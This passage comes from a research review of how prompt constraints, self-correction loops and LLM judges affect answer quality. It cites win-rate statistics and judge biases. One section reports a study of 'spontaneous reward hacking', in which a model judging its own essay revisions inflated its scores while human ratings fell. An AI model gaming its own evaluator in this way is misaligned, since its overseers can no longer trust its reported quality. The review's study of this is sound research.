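More ordinary constraints had similar effects. When the researchers told Qwen not to open with a phrase such as "Certainly!" or "Great question!", its answers shrank from 448 words to 113 on average, and their comprehensiveness fell by 40%. For Llama, comprehensiveness fell by 18%. Requiring cautious wording such as "may" or "evidence suggests" reduced it by about 26% for both models. Asking for plain language reduced it even more, but some of that loss is what the user asked for, since the constraint rules out technical terms.

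Human raters agreed with the judges. Ten people with graduate-level education in science or engineering compared 960 pairs of answers without knowing which was restricted or what the restriction was. They rated the restricted answers lower on comprehensiveness, by 17% for Mistral, 27% for Llama and 47% for Qwen. Ratings of helpfulness fell by almost as much, and ratings of accuracy fell less. The raters also found the restricted answers less concise, although these were usually much shorter. The raters' instructions distinguished conciseness from brevity, but raters who disliked an answer may also have marked it down on everything.

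The raters saw the request but not the ban on commas, so they gave no credit for obeying it. The results therefore measure how much the ban lowered quality apart from compliance. Someone who needed text without commas might still prefer the restricted answer.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also checked whether the restricted answers contained the same facts in fewer words. For eight of the prompts, GPT-4o listed the factual claims in each unrestricted answer and looked for them in the restricted one. On average, the restricted answers were 49.0% as long and contained 49.8% of the claims.

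This count probably overstates the loss. Two good answers to the same question will often choose different facts, and the study doesn't report how many claims two unrestricted answers share. When Mistral had to avoid lists, its answers to the eight prompts were slightly longer than the originals but kept only 59% of their claims. Across all 40 prompts, one judge rated its list-free answers slightly more comprehensive than the originals and another rated them slightly less. An answer can evidently lose about 40% of the original claims and still be about as good. Compared with Mistral's 59%, the average of 49.8% of claims kept is a modest drop, though Qwen's 38% still points to a serious one.

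The measured loss in quality depended heavily on whether GPT-4o-mini scored Llama's answers one at a time or compared the restricted and unrestricted answers side by side. Individual scoring can miss what a short, clear answer leaves out. The bans lowered quality by an average of 3.5% with individual scoring and 23.4% with pairwise comparison. For the ban on lists, individual scoring showed no loss, while pairwise comparison showed a 12.9% loss.

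The two procedures also used different criteria. The independent score averaged informativeness, depth, clarity and helpfulness, while the pairwise figure covers comprehensiveness alone. The pairwise prompt also included the instruction to "be discriminating, use the full scale", and some of the difference may come from this wording. A fairer test would have used the same criteria and instructions in both.

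### Do models plan a shorter answer?

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues call the collapse a failure of planning. In their account, the model can write a full answer that obeys the ban, but when the ban appears alongside the question, it plans a short answer before it starts writing. They attribute this to instruction tuning, which they believe ties a model's helpfulness to a few familiar templates.

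The paper's best evidence is the rewriting test, in which the model first answered the question with no ban and then rewrote its answer to obey one. Asked to explain vaccines without using "the", Qwen wrote 55 words in a single pass. Its unrestricted answer had 402 words, and its rewrite had 323, with the same seven steps. Across the three models, the rewrites kept between 59% and 96% of the unrestricted length. Llama and Mistral recovered almost fully. Qwen recovered 79% without "the" but only 40% without commas, so part of its problem may be that it struggles to write without commas.

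The test measured only length, so it doesn't establish that the rewrites were as good as the originals. Also, the rewriting prompt told the model to keep the answer comprehensive, while the single-pass prompt did not. Perhaps a single pass with the same reminder would also have produced a long answer. A model may interpret an odd ban as a sign that the user wants something plain and short, in which case it needs clearer instructions rather than a second pass. Adding that reminder to the single-pass prompt could have tested this.

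They also looked for the plan inside the models by training a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict an answer's length from the language model's internal activity just before it starts writing. In five tuned models, the probe explained between 51% and 94% of the variation in length, and it did best on the models whose answers had shrunk most. In two base models, it did worse than guessing the average length.

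This is weaker evidence than it appears. The probe's data included three versions of each question: one with no ban, one with a ban on commas and one with a ban on "the". Since the bans made answers so much shorter, a probe that only detected whether a ban was present would predict length quite well. It would also do best on the models with the largest drops, which is the pattern the researchers found.

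Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) provide a better test in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* because they trained probes to predict the length of answers to ordinary prompts. The probes worked with tuned models and, less accurately, with base models. This supports the idea that a model's activity contains information about the length of its answer before it writes a word. It also suggests that this ability doesn't come from instruction tuning alone.

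The comparison with base models is also hard to interpret because the researchers don't report how often those models followed the bans. They give figures for two of the tuned models, which both complied about 95% of the time. If a base model ignored a ban, there would be no reason to expect a worse answer. The base models' scores also had less room to fall, since their unrestricted answers scored about 6 out of 10 for comprehensiveness, compared with 8 or 9 for the tuned models. Instruction tuning may well cause the collapse, but this experiment can't show whether the base models followed the bans without losing quality or ignored them.

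Even so, the rewriting test is strong evidence that most of the lost length was avoidable under the bans, at least for Llama and Mistral. It is uncertain how far this applies to current models, because five of the seven models tested have 8 billion parameters or fewer, or use only about 3 billion at a time, and the study includes none of today's leading models. Comprehensiveness is also a narrow test of quality, since some users would welcome a shorter answer.

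### Required output formats

Software that uses a model's answer often needs it in a fixed format such as JSON. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) defines the tax as a model's performance when it answers freely minus its performance when it must use a particular format. The paper measures this tax across ten models and four formats, on mathematics, science questions, logic puzzles and writing.

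On the reasoning tasks, just asking for a format lowered the average accuracy of the six open-weight models by 1 to 7 percentage points. Many developers also use constrained decoding, in which a program blocks any text that would break the format. Turning it on raised the share of validly formatted answers from 56% to 92%, while accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 55.7%. The models had scored 61.5% when they could answer freely, so most of the loss came from asking for a format rather than enforcing it. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) similarly traces most of the losses that others have blamed on this technique to differences in prompts and output formats.

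Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, were slightly more accurate on average when the prompt specified a format. GPT-5.4 nano gained 7 to 14 points on logic puzzles, where the format seems to have made it work through the clues more carefully. As with Hakim's word limits, a constraint can improve an answer that would otherwise have been careless.

A format constraint can still make these models less accurate. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave several models harder problems and a more elaborate JSON format, and argues that formatting competes with reasoning when a model is near its limit. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on difficult mathematics fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because it ran out of space before finishing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition,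 but this is weaker evidence than the Haiku result because it reflects a net loss of only seven answers out of 133.

Constraints can also interact. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa et al., 2026) combined a required format with an assigned persona and urgent wording. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the combinations lowered accuracy by 3 to 12 points more than the separate effects would predict. The two GPT-4.1 models showed little or no such effect, and o3-mini did better with a required format than without one. The harm from a constraint therefore varies considerably between models, and testing constraints one at a time may miss the harm from combining them.

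### Answering first and complying afterwards

The format studies, which measured accuracy as well as length, support the idea behind the rewriting test. When Lee and colleagues let the open-weight models answer freely and then convert the answer to the required format, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two. In a similar test, Fan had models finish reasoning before producing any JSON, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini recovered 80% and 87% of their lost accuracy.

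This favours pipelines that revise over prompts that include every constraint from the start. If the model writes its first draft without rules about commas or JSON, it can focus on the request, and the second pass starts from a full answer. But this only works if the first draft is written without the constraints. DeCRIM's drafts were written under them, so they may have lost some quality before the first revision.

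If models write fuller answers when they ignore a difficult constraint, the drafts that DeCRIM's critic sent back may have been unusually good when judged without the constraints, and so hard to beat with any compliant revision. This could explain some of the losses on IFEval even if Mistral revised competently. This is a guess, because Ferraz and colleagues didn't compare the quality of compliant and non-compliant drafts.

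A second pass takes more time and computing power, and it can also lose material. In Lee and colleagues' writing test, the judged quality of Qwen3-8B's texts fell by 13.7 points when the model wrote directly in LaTeX, a typesetting format. When it wrote freely and then converted the text to LaTeX, quality still fell by 6.1 points, although the second pass only had to change the format.

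## What damage can the correction loop itself do?

In the LaTeX test, Qwen3-8B lost some quality in a second pass that had no faults to correct. Revision can harm an answer in four ways, regardless of how much the constraint itself lowers quality. The critic may flag a fault that isn't there, so the pipeline rewrites a draft that was fine. The refiner may fix a real fault but also change passages that were sound. The faulty draft stays in the prompt and may lead the model to repeat the mistake. Over several rounds, the loop may produce answers that satisfy a flawed critic without being any better.

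Nearly all the evidence is about either correctness (mostly in mathematics, code and puzzles) or compliance with constraints that a program can check. Only one of the main studies, a 2024 experiment with essays, had people rate overall quality.

### The break-even rule

Suppose that a share a of the drafts are correct, which for compliance means that they meet every constraint. One round of revision fixes a share c of the faulty drafts (the correction rate) and spoils a share e of the correct ones (the error-introduction rate). The share of correct answers afterwards is

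a′ = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)c.

The change is therefore (1 − a)c − ae, and revision helps only if

(1 − a)c > ae, or equivalently c/e > a/(1 − a).

*Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, 2026) proposes this inequality as a test of whether a pipeline should keep revising, and *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same condition independently. With 76.8% of drafts correct, as in DeCRIM's test on RealInstruct, the correction rate must be more than 3.3 times the error-introduction rate. With 95% correct, it must be more than 19 times as high, so even correcting every wrong draft wouldn't make up for spoiling more than about 5% of the correct ones.

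An experiment by Reitich shows how accuracy can fall even when c is larger than e. The small model Llama 3.2 solved 419 of 500 arithmetic problems, then tried all of them again with Mistral's worked solutions in the prompt. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers (40%) and spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones (27%), so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When the models swapped roles, Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Mistral had far more wrong answers to correct, and Llama's solutions were more reliable.

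Liu and Meng measured both rates for seven models on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of multi-step reasoning questions. Only three models avoided a loss: o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini broke even. The other four, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. An error-introduction rate of about 0.5% separated the two groups. The rule implies a threshold this low for accurate models. A model that is right 95% of the time and fixes 10% of its mistakes will lose accuracy if it spoils more than 0.53% of its correct answers.

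Stronger models' remaining mistakes may also be harder for them to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), two weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. If that holds generally, a better model needs a higher ratio of corrections to new errors but corrects a smaller share of its mistakes.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the calculation to repeated revision. If c and e stay the same in every round, the share of correct answers after t rounds is

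a₍t₎ = L − (1 − c − e)ᵗ(L − a₀), where L = c/(c + e).

If each round fixes 20% of the faulty answers and spoils 5% of the correct ones, accuracy moves towards L = 80%. It will rise slowly if 76.8% of the drafts are correct, and fall if 90% are. The one-round rule is met exactly when accuracy starts below L.

The rule treats every answer as right or wrong, so in DeCRIM it can explain changes in compliance but not the drop in quality. The ideal critic left passing drafts alone, so e was zero, but the revised IFEval answers still lost to their drafts more often than they won. The drop in quality therefore came from revising drafts that did need fixing.

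### False alarms and missed faults

A model that reviews its own work without help can easily spoil more than it fixes. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues that Reitich reanalyses, GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 grade-school mathematics problems correctly, but only 183 after one round of self-correction. Since only nine answers had been wrong, the review spoiled between eight and 17 correct ones. When the researchers used the known solutions to keep GPT-4 from revising correct answers, its score rose to 195. Those solutions aren't available in real use, but a verifier gives the same protection for a constraint such as a hashtag ban.

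Changing the prompt can also offer some protection. Liu and Meng had GPT-4o-mini verify its answer first, which cut its error-introduction rate from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. A 2% rate can lower the score by at most two points in one round, so the original loss presumably built up over several rounds. The gain was small because the new prompt didn't make the model much better at fixing real mistakes.

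Critics also miss faults, and this seems to be the larger problem on difficult open-ended work. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, such as whether an essay covers a particular point. An answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it satisfies every item. The models wrote a first answer and then had four chances to revise it, either unaided or with a list of the items they had failed.

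| Model | First answer: passed (%) | Revised unaided: passed (%) | Revised with feedback: passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |

No model gained more than 2.6 points unaided, and many got slightly worse, but most of the larger models could make the changes once they knew what was missing. Showing Gemini 2.5 Pro the complete checklist raised its final score from 31.3% to 75.8%. When the feedback covered only half of the items, models fixed those and made little progress on the rest.

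The gains from feedback are probably somewhat inflated. GPT-4.1 both supplied the verdicts behind the feedback and graded the revisions, much as DeCRIM's ideal critic did. The researchers also used reference answers to help write many of the checklists, so an item could reveal part of the solution. The checklists measure whether an answer is correct and complete, not whether a reader would prefer it to the draft. A pipeline for constraints has an advantage over an unaided model in RefineBench, because the user has already stated the conditions.

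The overall pass rate can also hide damage. Lee, Kim and colleagues tracked DeepSeek-R1's results across successive unaided revisions. Their figures appear to count checklist items, since the share correct is far higher than the share of whole answers that passed. In the first revision, R1 broke about 6% of the items it had satisfied and fixed about 3% of the others. In the second, it broke 43% and fixed 14%. The share of satisfied items fell from 45% to 33% over the two revisions, while the pass rate rose from 8.1% to 8.6%. Instruction-level accuracy has the same weakness, because an answer that already fails one constraint can break others without lowering the score. The break and fix rates also changed too much between revisions for the formula with constant c and e to predict the outcome.

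In their survey of research up to May 2024, Kamoi and colleagues had also identified feedback as the bottleneck. They found that self-correction worked well with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, or after developers had fine-tuned a model for the job on a lot of data. They warned that some positive results came from unfair tests, in which researchers had compared revisions with drafts from weak prompts or used the correct answers to guide the revision. Ferraz and colleagues avoided the first problem by telling Mistral to follow all the constraints when they asked it for drafts.

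Other results are more favourable. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, a benchmark covering common sense, mathematics and code, found that self-correction methods can raise accuracy, especially on complex reasoning. But models built for reasoning gained little, and asking a model to work step by step was competitive with more elaborate methods. Even in RefineBench, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points on law questions without any feedback.

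### Changing what was already right

Even when a critique is correct, the refiner still has to carry it out. In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) tested how much model size matters at each stage by varying the size of the writer, the critic or the refiner while keeping the other two at the largest size. The five tasks were planning meetings, summarising news, solving logic puzzles, speeding up programs and adding a sentence to a story. The pipeline revised each answer once.

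The test used two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. With Qwen3, the size of the refiner mattered most on all five tasks. With Gemma 3, the refiner's size mattered most on two tasks and the writer's on the other three. The critic's size mattered least on every task in both families. On program speed, Qwen3's results varied by 50 points with the size of the refiner and by 4 with the size of the critic.

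Ferraz and colleagues, by contrast, found that better criticism improved compliance more than anything else. The two findings are compatible because Ferraz and colleagues compared critics of very different accuracy, always with the same refiner, whereas Yang and colleagues' critics differed much less. On the logic puzzles, 64% of the smallest critic's comments and 70% of the largest critic's were free of misleading advice. The larger critic's main advantage was that it detected more faults. In one meeting plan, both critics identified that a 60-minute meeting should have lasted 75 minutes, but only the larger one identified that another meeting fell outside the person's available hours.

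With the largest Qwen3 model as writer and critic, 12 of the 30 combinations of task and refiner size did worse than the first draft. The researchers read 50 failures by the smallest refiner (0.6 billion parameters). In 41 of them, the refiner changed correct parts of the answer while trying to apply a critique that wasn't misleading. In the other nine, it followed bad advice that the 32-billion-parameter refiner ignored.

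These 50 cases come from the most extreme pairing, in which a small model rewrites the work of one 50 times its size. Few developers would use that setup, and the researchers chose cases where the large refiner had done better. The cases therefore show how a weak refiner fails but don't measure how often an ordinary one does. Most of the scores also measure correctness or coverage rather than overall quality. The story task comes closest, since GPT-4 rated how well the new sentence fitted the story, and there too the refiner's size mattered most.

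Much stronger models sometimes make the same mistake. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on 200 tool-calling tasks with an average of seven types of constraint, such as a limit on the number of calls or a required format for the final answer. A program checked each step and sent back detailed feedback on any violation. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.4% of its violations. The other models corrected fewer than 60%, including o3, which corrected only 18.6%. When Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 used extended reasoning, they sometimes altered correct values while fixing others.

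Correction still helped a lot. With extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14.8% of the tasks without any violation and 34.2% when violations that it later corrected were allowed. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 18.2% and 24.5%. These scores require the model to solve the task as well as obey the constraints, so compliance and correctness rose together. The correction rates may understate how well the models can revise text, since a model can't undo a tool call it has already made.

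The best current models almost always meet constraints that concern only the text. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 19 models revise passages up to eight times to meet requirements such as an exact word count. A program reported every remaining violation after each attempt. Averaged over three kinds of constraint, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 99.8% of the time, Claude Opus 5 99.0%, and Qwen3 1.7B 17.4%.

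The weaker models often failed to act on unambiguous feedback. Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change in length was zero for requests ranging from cutting 10 words to adding 20. Bad first drafts didn't explain the failures, because when Llama 3.1 8B and three other small models revised the same drafts, Llama's success rate was 42 to 77 points higher than the others'. The study measured only compliance, so a revision that reached the right word count through padding would still count as a success.

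### Drafts that anchor the revision

A refiner normally has the faulty draft in its context. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes it repeat the fault. Eleven reasoning models attempted problems from scratch, then attempted them again with one or two wrong solutions in the prompt and an instruction to verify each one first. The problems were ones that strong open models solved only some of the time.

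Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 points. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, dropped from 51.9% to 17.5% on problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. The strongest models lost much less. With one wrong solution in the prompt, GPT-5 lost at most about six points on any of the four sets of competition problems, and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most four. Each set contains only 10 to 21 problems, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

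On most tasks, telling the models that the solution was wrong didn't remove the effect. To see what the models were copying, the researchers used a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The models' new calculations were closer in structure to the wrong one than the calculations they had produced from scratch were.

This study compares revising a draft with starting again. Every draft was wrong, so even a 17.5% success rate is an improvement. The results favour a fresh attempt over a revision, but they don't show that revision makes a wrong answer worse. They also may not apply to following constraints. In DeCRIM, new answers and revisions met the constraints about equally often when the critic was ideal. Staying close to the draft is a disadvantage when its whole approach is wrong, but a user would want this when the only fault is, for example, a hashtag.

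In a real loop, the model may also start from a correct draft. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own solutions, its accuracy gradually declined, while taking the most common answer from several independent attempts improved it. Cheng and colleagues then trained the model to start again whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. When the prompt contained a wrong solution, this training raised accuracy from 17.5% to 40.6% on the 2024 AIME problems, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on the 2025 problems. It also made the model worse at using correct drafts.

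Other material in the prompt can do similar harm. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included material from another model, intended as help, the first model broke 100.

Jiang and colleagues found a more literal kind of anchoring, in which failed runs often returned to the exact text of an earlier version. Runs were much less likely to succeed after such a repeat. Removing the earlier conversation, while keeping the current draft and the feedback, changed how often models escaped the repetition but didn't reliably help them succeed. DeCRIM therefore probably didn't solve the problem by leaving earlier versions out of the prompt.

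### Repeated revision for a flawed critic

More rounds also give a critic more chances to wrongly pass an answer. Suppose a critic wrongly passes 10% of non-compliant answers, independently in each round. An answer that never becomes compliant then has a 65% chance of passing within ten rounds (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Because the loop stops at the first pass, it tends to return the version the critic wrongly passed. If the same critic also supplies the final score, that version counts as a success.

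Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, observed something like this with overall quality. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. One model acted as both judge and author, scoring each essay and suggesting improvements, then rewriting it, five times in all. They ran this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three human annotators with a background in the humanities scored each version using the same criteria.

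With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and the human scores for its later versions were rising. Both models are several generations old, so the study is better evidence that judge and human scores can diverge than of how often they do today.

The judge seems to have inflated its scores because it took part in the conversation. A second copy of GPT-3.5, which saw one essay at a time and none of the earlier exchanges, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was clear when judge and author saw the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the criteria in the same way. But each condition had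 only 23 essays, so the non-significant result is weak evidence that the problem had gone away.

The human scores for GPT-3.5's essays kept rising on only one of the four criteria, grammar and punctuation. Scores for depth, detail and style levelled off after the first revision or fell in later ones. Grammar and punctuation is also the criterion closest to a constraint a program could check. No annotator saw more than one version of the same essay, so none of them directly compared a draft with its revision.

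## What does a pairwise win rate show, and what can it hide?

In a pairwise comparison, a judge directly compares a draft with its revision, which Pan and colleagues' study did not do. The win rate depends on how the researchers count ties, which answers they include, and, if the judge is an LLM, its biases.

### From verdicts to a win rate

When the judge sees each pair in both orders, as in the DeCRIM experiment, the researchers must combine the two verdicts into one.

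*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) has a judge compare each of N pairs of answers twice, once in each order, and sorts the pairs into four groups. The judge prefers the same answer both times in C pairs, declares a tie both times in T pairs, reverses its preference in B pairs, and declares a tie in only one order in U pairs. The judge's consistency is (C + T)/N, and only the C pairs have a clear winner.

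Ferraz and colleagues counted both B and T pairs as ties, and they don't explain how they handled U pairs. When GPT-4 was the critic on IFEval, the revision won 13.8% of comparisons and lost 34.6%, which leaves 51.6% as ties.

The same verdicts can produce very different headline figures:

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Result for the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Count as losses | 13.8 | 13.8% |
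| Leave out | 13.8 / (13.8 + 34.6) | 28.5% |
| Count as half a win | 13.8 + 51.6/2 | 39.6% |
| Count as "no worse" | 13.8 + 51.6 | 65.4% |
| Report wins minus losses | 13.8 − 34.6 | −20.8 points |

A win rate that leaves out ties shows which side the judge favours when it has a preference, but not how often it has one. If a pipeline's revisions won 1% of comparisons, lost 3% and tied the other 96%, its win rate would be 25%, even though revising rarely made a difference. Subtracting losses from wins gives −2 points, which better reflects the size of the effect.

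The choice of denominator matters as much. These percentages cover only revised answers, about a quarter of DeCRIM's total. If that share holds for the GPT-4 critic, a net of −20.8 points among revised answers is −5.2 points over all answers, because every other user receives the draft unchanged. A developer needs the first figure to know what rewriting does to an answer and the second to decide whether to turn the pipeline on. The two figures can rank critics differently. A critic that sends back 60% of drafts with a net of −10 points among revised answers has a net of −6 over all answers, while one that sends back 25% with a net of −20 has a net of −5.

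By the earlier estimate, the ideal critic sent back about 216 of the 541 IFEval drafts. Out of every 100 prompts, about 20 went from non-compliant to compliant, while the judge preferred the revision on 8 and the draft on 12. Many developers would accept that trade-off, although it looks like a clear failure when judged only by the win rate among revised answers.

### How much of the margin could be chance?

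The DeCRIM paper reports neither win and loss counts nor confidence intervals. The counts below are reconstructed from its percentages for the ideal critic.

On IFEval, the 216 revised answers had 44 wins (20.4%) and 66 losses (30.6%). On RealInstruct, the baseline failure rate implies about 70 revised answers, but no whole numbers out of 70 give the published 33.3% and 22.2%. The total is more likely 72, because 24 and 16 out of 72 give those percentages.

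A sign test leaves out the ties and asks how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. With n decisive pairs, of which the less successful side won w, the probability is

p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,w)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of n.

| Dataset | Won | Lost | Tied | p | Net margin, with approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
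| RealInstruct | 24 | 16 | 32 | 0.27 | +11 points (−6 to +28) |
| IFEval | 44 | 66 | 106 | 0.045 | −10 points (−20 to −1) |

A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as RealInstruct's about a quarter of the time, so the gain there is compatible with chance. The loss on IFEval is borderline, because p would have been about 0.07 if one verdict had gone the other way. The gap of about 21 points between the two datasets is also borderline, with an interval from roughly 2 to 41 points.

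The results with the GPT-4 critic are stronger evidence of a loss. If it sent back a quarter of the IFEval drafts, or about 135, the revisions won about 19 comparisons and lost 47, which gives a p-value of about 0.001. But the figure of 135 is a guess, and this was the worst of the six DeCRIM results on IFEval.

Those six losing margins are not six independent confirmations, because every critic worked on the same prompts and started from the same kind of draft. *OSCAR* (2026), a method for ranking models from judges' verdicts, calculates confidence intervals that account for several judgments of the same prompt. Researchers who count both orders, or every round of revision, as separate evidence will get intervals that are too narrow.

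The sign test also assumes that the judge's verdicts are correct. If a judge makes random mistakes, the win rate moves towards 50%. Suppose people would prefer the revision in 30% of pairs and the judge picks the wrong answer 30% of the time. The measured win rate is then 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, which understates how often people prefer the original. A judge with a consistent bias can create a margin where there is none, and adding more pairs makes the wrong result look more certain.

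### What a loss means

DeCRIM's judge saw the constraints, so it should have given a revision credit for removing a forbidden hashtag. A simple model of the judge's preference for the revision is

S = w·d·ΔC + ΔQ + b.

Here ΔC is the gain in compliance, d is 1 if the judge notices the gain and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the weight it gives to compliance. ΔQ is the change in everything else that makes the answer good, and b is any bias towards irrelevant features of one of the texts. The revision loses when S is below zero.

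The judge may have missed the hashtag and chosen the draft because the new joke was slightly weaker. It may have noticed the hashtag but given it little weight. The new joke may have been so much worse that a careful human would also have chosen the draft. Or the judge may have favored the draft for its emojis. All four cases are recorded as the same loss, so the win rate doesn't show which one occurred.

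Given the wording of the DeCRIM prompt, a judge could plausibly give compliance little weight. The judge is told to choose the answer that better follows the user's instructions, but compliance isn't on the list of qualities to consider. A judge could reasonably include it under helpfulness.

This task also differed from those Prometheus 2 was trained on. Kim and colleagues built the model by averaging the weights of two others, one trained to score single answers and one trained to compare pairs. Each training comparison came with one specific criterion, but Ferraz and colleagues gave Prometheus 2 a broad list of qualities.

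### Polished answers that ignore the instruction

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, tested whether judges can tell a plain answer that follows the instruction from an attractive one that doesn't. Their test, LLMBar, has 419 pairs of answers, each with one that is objectively better. Experts agreed with one another on 94% of them, compared with 63% on MT-Bench, the set of open-ended questions that Zheng and colleagues used.

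One hundred of the pairs come from existing collections of human preferences, which the researchers filtered and corrected. They built the other 319 to mislead. In the largest group of these, the right answer is a weak model's reply to the actual instruction. The wrong answer is a stronger writer's reply to a similar instruction, so it reads well but doesn't do what was asked.

*RewardBench* (2024) includes LLMBar and reports results for the same 7-billion-parameter version of Prometheus 2 that judged DeCRIM. The table compares these with Zeng and colleagues' results for GPT-4, both with a basic prompt and with added rules such as putting honest execution of the instruction first. Guessing would score 50%.

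| Source of the wrong answer | Pairs | GPT-4 (%) | GPT-4 with rules (%) | Prometheus 2 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing preference data | 100 | 93.5 | 95.5 | 77.5 |
| A stronger writer's reply to a similar instruction | 134 | 64.2 | 78.7 | 26.9 |
| ChatGPT's reply to an instruction altered by GPT-4 | 92 | 76.6 | 86.4 | 36.4 |
| GPT-4, asked for an unhelpful answer that looks good | 47 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 54.3 |
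| The researchers' own constructions | 46 | 75.0 | 80.4 | 57.6 |

In the two largest misleading groups, Prometheus 2 usually picked the polished answer over the one that did what the user asked. That is a serious problem for a study that relies on Prometheus 2 to weigh compliance against other qualities.

The scores below 50% are partly due to Zeng and colleagues discarding candidates that judges based on ChatGPT mostly got right, which left pairs that are unusually hard for judges with similar weaknesses. The 77.5% on more ordinary pairs is a better guide to everyday use. DeCRIM's prompt may also have helped its judge, because it mentioned following instructions, and the rules in Zeng and colleagues' prompt helped GPT-4. The wrong answers in LLMBar usually miss the request itself, whereas a DeCRIM draft may have done the request well but broken one constraint, a smaller fault that a judge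 is probably more likely to overlook.

A judge's preference for polished text could explain why the results differ between the datasets. A revision on RealInstruct often adds something the user asked for, such as a missing definition, which makes the answer look more complete. On IFEval, the answer may look odder after revision because it is now all in lowercase or has no commas. A judge swayed by appearance would favour revisions on RealInstruct and drafts on IFEval. Human readers might well do the same, especially if they didn't care about the formatting instructions. No one has rejudged the DeCRIM pairs to test this explanation.

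### Position bias

Position bias varies widely between judges. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, presenting each pair in both orders, and measured how far the share of verdicts for the first position was from one half. The difference was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose one position about 69% of the time. Some of the most biased judges were also among the most consistent when asked the same question again, so repeating a comparison in the same order won't reveal the bias.

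*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that position bias had almost disappeared in the five 2026 LLM judges it tested. Other recent results are much less reassuring. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared answers that contained advertising, and swapping the order produced inconsistent verdicts 31.4% of the time on average and 24.4% of the time for the most consistent judge. When the four judges in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* had to choose one of two summaries, the order changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs.

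These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because Norman and colleagues' measure balances verdicts for the first position against verdicts for the second. A judge that favors the first position on some pairs and the second on others can therefore score close to zero even if its verdicts often change with the order. Position bias also depends on the material being compared. Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by only 4.1 points on MT-Bench, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that it strongly favored the second position when comparing summaries. Among 908 pairs on which the order affected its verdict, it chose the second position both times in 794 and the first position both times in one.

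When two answers are hard to tell apart, judges probably choose based on the order in which the answers appear. A draft and a light revision of it can be nearly identical, so a judge with low average position bias on MT-Bench may be more biased in a self-correction pipeline.

Judging each pair in both orders stops position bias from favouring either side, but it doesn't recover the information that the bias hides. A judge that always picked the first answer would turn every pair into a tie under DeCRIM's rule. Averaging the two verdicts has a similar weakness. *OSCAR* estimates how strongly differences in quality affect each judge's preferences. On one dataset, its estimate for Llama 4 Scout when averaging over both orders was only 54% of its estimate when the statistical model accounted for position. Some of DeCRIM's many ties may therefore be pairs that did differ in quality, but for which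 Prometheus 2's verdict changed with the order.

### Length and style

Longer answers often contain more, so a judge that prefers them isn't always wrong. The trouble starts when a model can raise its win rate just by writing more. This happened with AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction, which *RainbowPO* (2024) describes as a logistic regression on the model, the instruction and the difference in length. In simplified form,

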